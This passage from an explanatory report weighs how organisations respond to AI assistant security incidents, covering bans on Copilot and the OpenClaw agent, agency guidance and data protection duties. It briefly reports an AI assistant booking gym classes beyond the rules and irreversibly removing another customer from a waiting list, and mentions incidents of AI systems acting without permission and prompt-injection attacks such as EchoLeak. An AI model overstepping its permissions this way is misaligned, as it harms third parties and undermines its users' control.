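| 100 million | Withdrawal | Withdrawal |

Withdrawal becomes the best option once a leak would cost more than about 43 million at a 25% belief, or about 86 million at a 10% belief. A small business and a large hospital that use the same product could therefore agree about what a report shows and still reach opposite decisions.

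Restricted use is the best option at 25% only if the restrictions work. With a 20 million leak, they have to cut the chance of a leak by at least 57%, or withdrawal is better. Telling staff to be careful is unlikely to achieve that, but stopping the assistant from reading strangers' messages could, if those messages are the main way attackers get in.

Learning the cause of a failure often takes weeks, and a temporary restriction can make sense in the meantime. At a 25% belief, a month of restricted use forgoes about 42,000 in benefits but reduces the expected loss by about 77,000. If the cause turns out to be an ordinary bug that the vendor has repaired, the organisation can restore full use.

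A single figure for the cost of a leak hides the fact that a few breaches cause far larger losses than the rest. A law firm that would not survive leaking its clients' secrets should be more cautious than the average loss would justify. A hospital's accounts also leave out much of the harm, because patients whose records become public bear it themselves.

### What followed bans and restrictions

In May 2023, Samsung Electronics barred staff from using generative AI tools on company devices and internal networks after engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT. ChatGPT had not malfunctioned. Samsung worried that it could not easily retrieve or delete material held on another company's servers. In November it presented its own model, Samsung Gauss, which its employees were already using. The ban was part of a move to AI under the company's own control, so it is a poor example of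 a company giving up the benefits of AI.

In March 2024 the US House of Representatives told its staff to stop using Copilot because its cybersecurity office thought the assistant might send House data to cloud services the House had not approved. In September 2025 the House announced that it would offer staff Copilot with stronger data protections. A version with different terms could meet the original objection, which was about where data went, but the new terms alone would not have protected staff against an attack like EchoLeak, which had become public three months earlier.

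In 2026 many organisations restricted OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own computers and connect to their email, calendars and messaging apps. Krebs on Security (2026) notes that it is most useful when it has complete access to a person's digital life. Restricted use is therefore hard to offer, because limiting access removes much of the reason to install it. The agent also supports add-ons written by other users. Cisco scanned 31,000 agent add-ons and found at least one vulnerability in 26% of them, according to the law firm Baker Botts (2026).

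*AI Freely Controls Computers* (Seo, 2026) reports that the South Korean internet companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun told employees in February that they could not freely use OpenClaw at work. Kakao said it wanted to protect the company's information. Yet Digital Today's *Kakao PlayMCP supports integration with open source AI OpenClaw* reports that Kakao connected the agent to its developer platform, which gives access to services such as its calendar and maps. The two decisions are compatible because an agent on an employee's computer can reach Kakao's secrets, whereas a customer who connects one to a personal calendar mainly risks their own data.

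Chinese officials took a similarly mixed approach in March. According to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices. Some banned it, even on personal phones that used the company's network, while others required approval first. Several had to report existing installations for superiors to check. Meanwhile, local governments were offering millions of yuan in subsidies to companies that built products on OpenClaw. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* adds that a national vulnerability database published guidelines for using OpenClaw safely, and that the central bank separately warned the financial sector about AI.

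These organisations mostly responded to OpenClaw's design, which openly combined private data, outside content and a way to communicate, so they did not need a leak of their own to act. Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026) reported a claimed total of more than three million users by April, so the restrictions did not end the product's popularity. None of these reports shows whether the restrictions prevented leaks. That would require comparing leaks at organisations that restricted the agent with leaks at similar organisations that didn't.

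### When caution has costs of its own

Banning an AI tool can lead employees to use it where their employer can't see. Hale (2026) reports in *New study claims most of us are now using unauthorized AI tools* that two-thirds of workers use AI tools their employers have not approved, and that workers are sharing sensitive business and customer information with public AI services. The law firm Baker Botts expects employees to get around bans on OpenClaw, and suggests explaining the risks and offering an approved alternative. That expectation is the lawyers' judgement, not a measurement. Hale's figure doesn't show that bans cause unapproved use either, since staff may also turn to outside tools because their employer offers none or because the approved tool is worse.

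The three-option example valued withdrawal at exactly zero, but unapproved use could change that. If withdrawal drives some staff to personal AI accounts, and this adds a 1% yearly chance of the same 20 million leak, withdrawal has an expected cost of 0.2 million a year. It is then the best option only when the belief in a flaw exceeds about 87%, up from about 61%. This assumes that restricted use would keep those staff on the approved product, and it ignores any time they save with their own tools.

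A ban also deprives the organisation of whatever the assistant was doing well. The Asia Business Daily reported the South Korean bans alongside praise for OpenClaw's practical usefulness. In a hospital, a ban that protects records may also take up doctors' time and delay letters and appointments. The size of the loss depends on the alternatives. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest that organisations consider other ways to handle repetitive tasks, including dropping tasks of little value. If an ordinary program can sort a hospital's referrals nearly as well as the agent, the hospital loses little on that task by banning the agent.

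### What security agencies advise

The agencies' joint guidance of May 2026 is stricter than the three-option example. It recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. A hospital that followed this advice would not have given an agent full access to patient records, so a report of a leak elsewhere would not change its decision. The three-option example is more useful to an organisation that has already accepted some of the risk, or that uses an assistant with fewer powers.

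For permitted uses, the agencies recommend starting with little access and increasing it gradually. An organisation should reduce an agent's freedom after failures, require human approval for consequential steps, and set the agent to stop and ask when it is uncertain. ASIS International's *Agentic AI Safety Guidance* quotes their conclusion that organisations should continually reassess agents as threats change. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also wants a person to be accountable for the decision to deploy an agent and the access it receives. DIGIT reports that the NCSC considers an agent not ready if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain what it does.

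The *2026 NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), from Ireland's separate cyber security centre (NCSC-IE), is more encouraging and fully supports the secure adoption of AI across the public sector. It concerns AI in general while the joint guidance concerns agents, so the two positions are less opposed than they look. An Irish public body could follow both by adopting a tool that drafts letters and keeping agents away from citizens' files.

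In August 2026 the NCSC issued interim advice after several incidents in which AI systems had acted without permission. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC tells organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs before choosing safeguards, and not to rely only on the protections built into the model. It says agents should run in a sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach. Each agent should have its own identity, only the permissions its task requires, and credentials that expire quickly. Organisations should block network connections by default, keep records that the agent can't alter, and be able to cut it off immediately. They may also want to run early trials in office hours, when people are around to notice trouble.

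This advice is mainly for organisations that build the environments where agents work. A law firm that buys a finished assistant usually can't choose the assistant's sandbox or inspect its internal records. But the firm can limit which folders the assistant may open, and ask the vendor how quickly it could shut the assistant off.

None of this advice is a method for judging another organisation's incident, though some of it comes close. The joint guidance recommends that organisations share intelligence with trusted partners and update their risk models to reflect "emerging malicious trends", a phrase that fits attacks better than accidents. It also recommends rolling back an agent's autonomy "in response to failures", but doesn't specify whether failures at other organisations should count.

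A short notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) shows the gap more clearly. On 10 August, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the rules allowed, and had removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. The next day the agency cited the case as an example of an agent achieving its goal in a way its user hadn't intended, and repeated its advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks. It did not explain how an organisation could tell whether its own agent might do something similar. A bank would want to know whether the booking system had failed to check permissions, because a stricter system might have blocked the same agent.

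The US standards agency NIST addresses other organisations' incidents more directly in its *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide published in 2023. The framework lists public incident reports and experience with AI in similar contexts among the evidence that organisations should use to estimate how likely and how serious an AI system's effects could be. But it doesn't set out how to decide which reports are relevant or how much weight to give them, so deployers still have to answer questions about components, access and repairs on their own.

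### Duties under data protection law

Data protection law is binding, unlike most advice from security agencies. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that decides how to use personal data must protect it with security appropriate to the risk. It may share the data only with suppliers that offer sufficient guarantees, and this rule usually covers the AI vendor. Before high-risk processing, such as large-scale use of health records, it must assess the likely effect on the people concerned. It must review that assessment when the risk changes. The UK has similar rules.

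Although the GDPR has no specific rule about incidents at other organisations, a published flaw in a product that a hospital uses can change the risk to its patients and so give the hospital a reason to review its assessment. A hospital that ignored a well-documented flaw and later suffered the same leak would probably struggle to argue that its security had been appropriate. The duty to report a breach is narrower because it covers only personal data the organisation is responsible for, so news of EchoLeak alone did not oblige Copilot's customers to report anything to a regulator. HIPAA, the US federal law on health information, similarly requires hospitals to assess risks and re-evaluate their security when circumstances change.

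Regulators have differed over how urgent the problem is. Spain's data protection authority was the first in Europe to publish guidance this detailed on agents, covering prompt injection, poor control over what agents can access, and weak human oversight, according to IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals. The Dutch authority warned people not to use tools such as OpenClaw. Soon afterwards the UK Information Commissioner, John Edwards, described agents as a future concern, according to *Agentic AI a future problem, says UK data protection commissioner* (Hersey, 2026). A British hospital would be unwise to treat that remark as permission, because its existing duties cover any agent that handles patient records.

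The GDPR also requires organisations to be able to show that they comply. A deployer that decides an incident doesn't apply to it should therefore record its reasons, the date and the settings it checked. If someone later connects the assistant to outside email or a larger archive, the record will show which of those reasons no longer hold.
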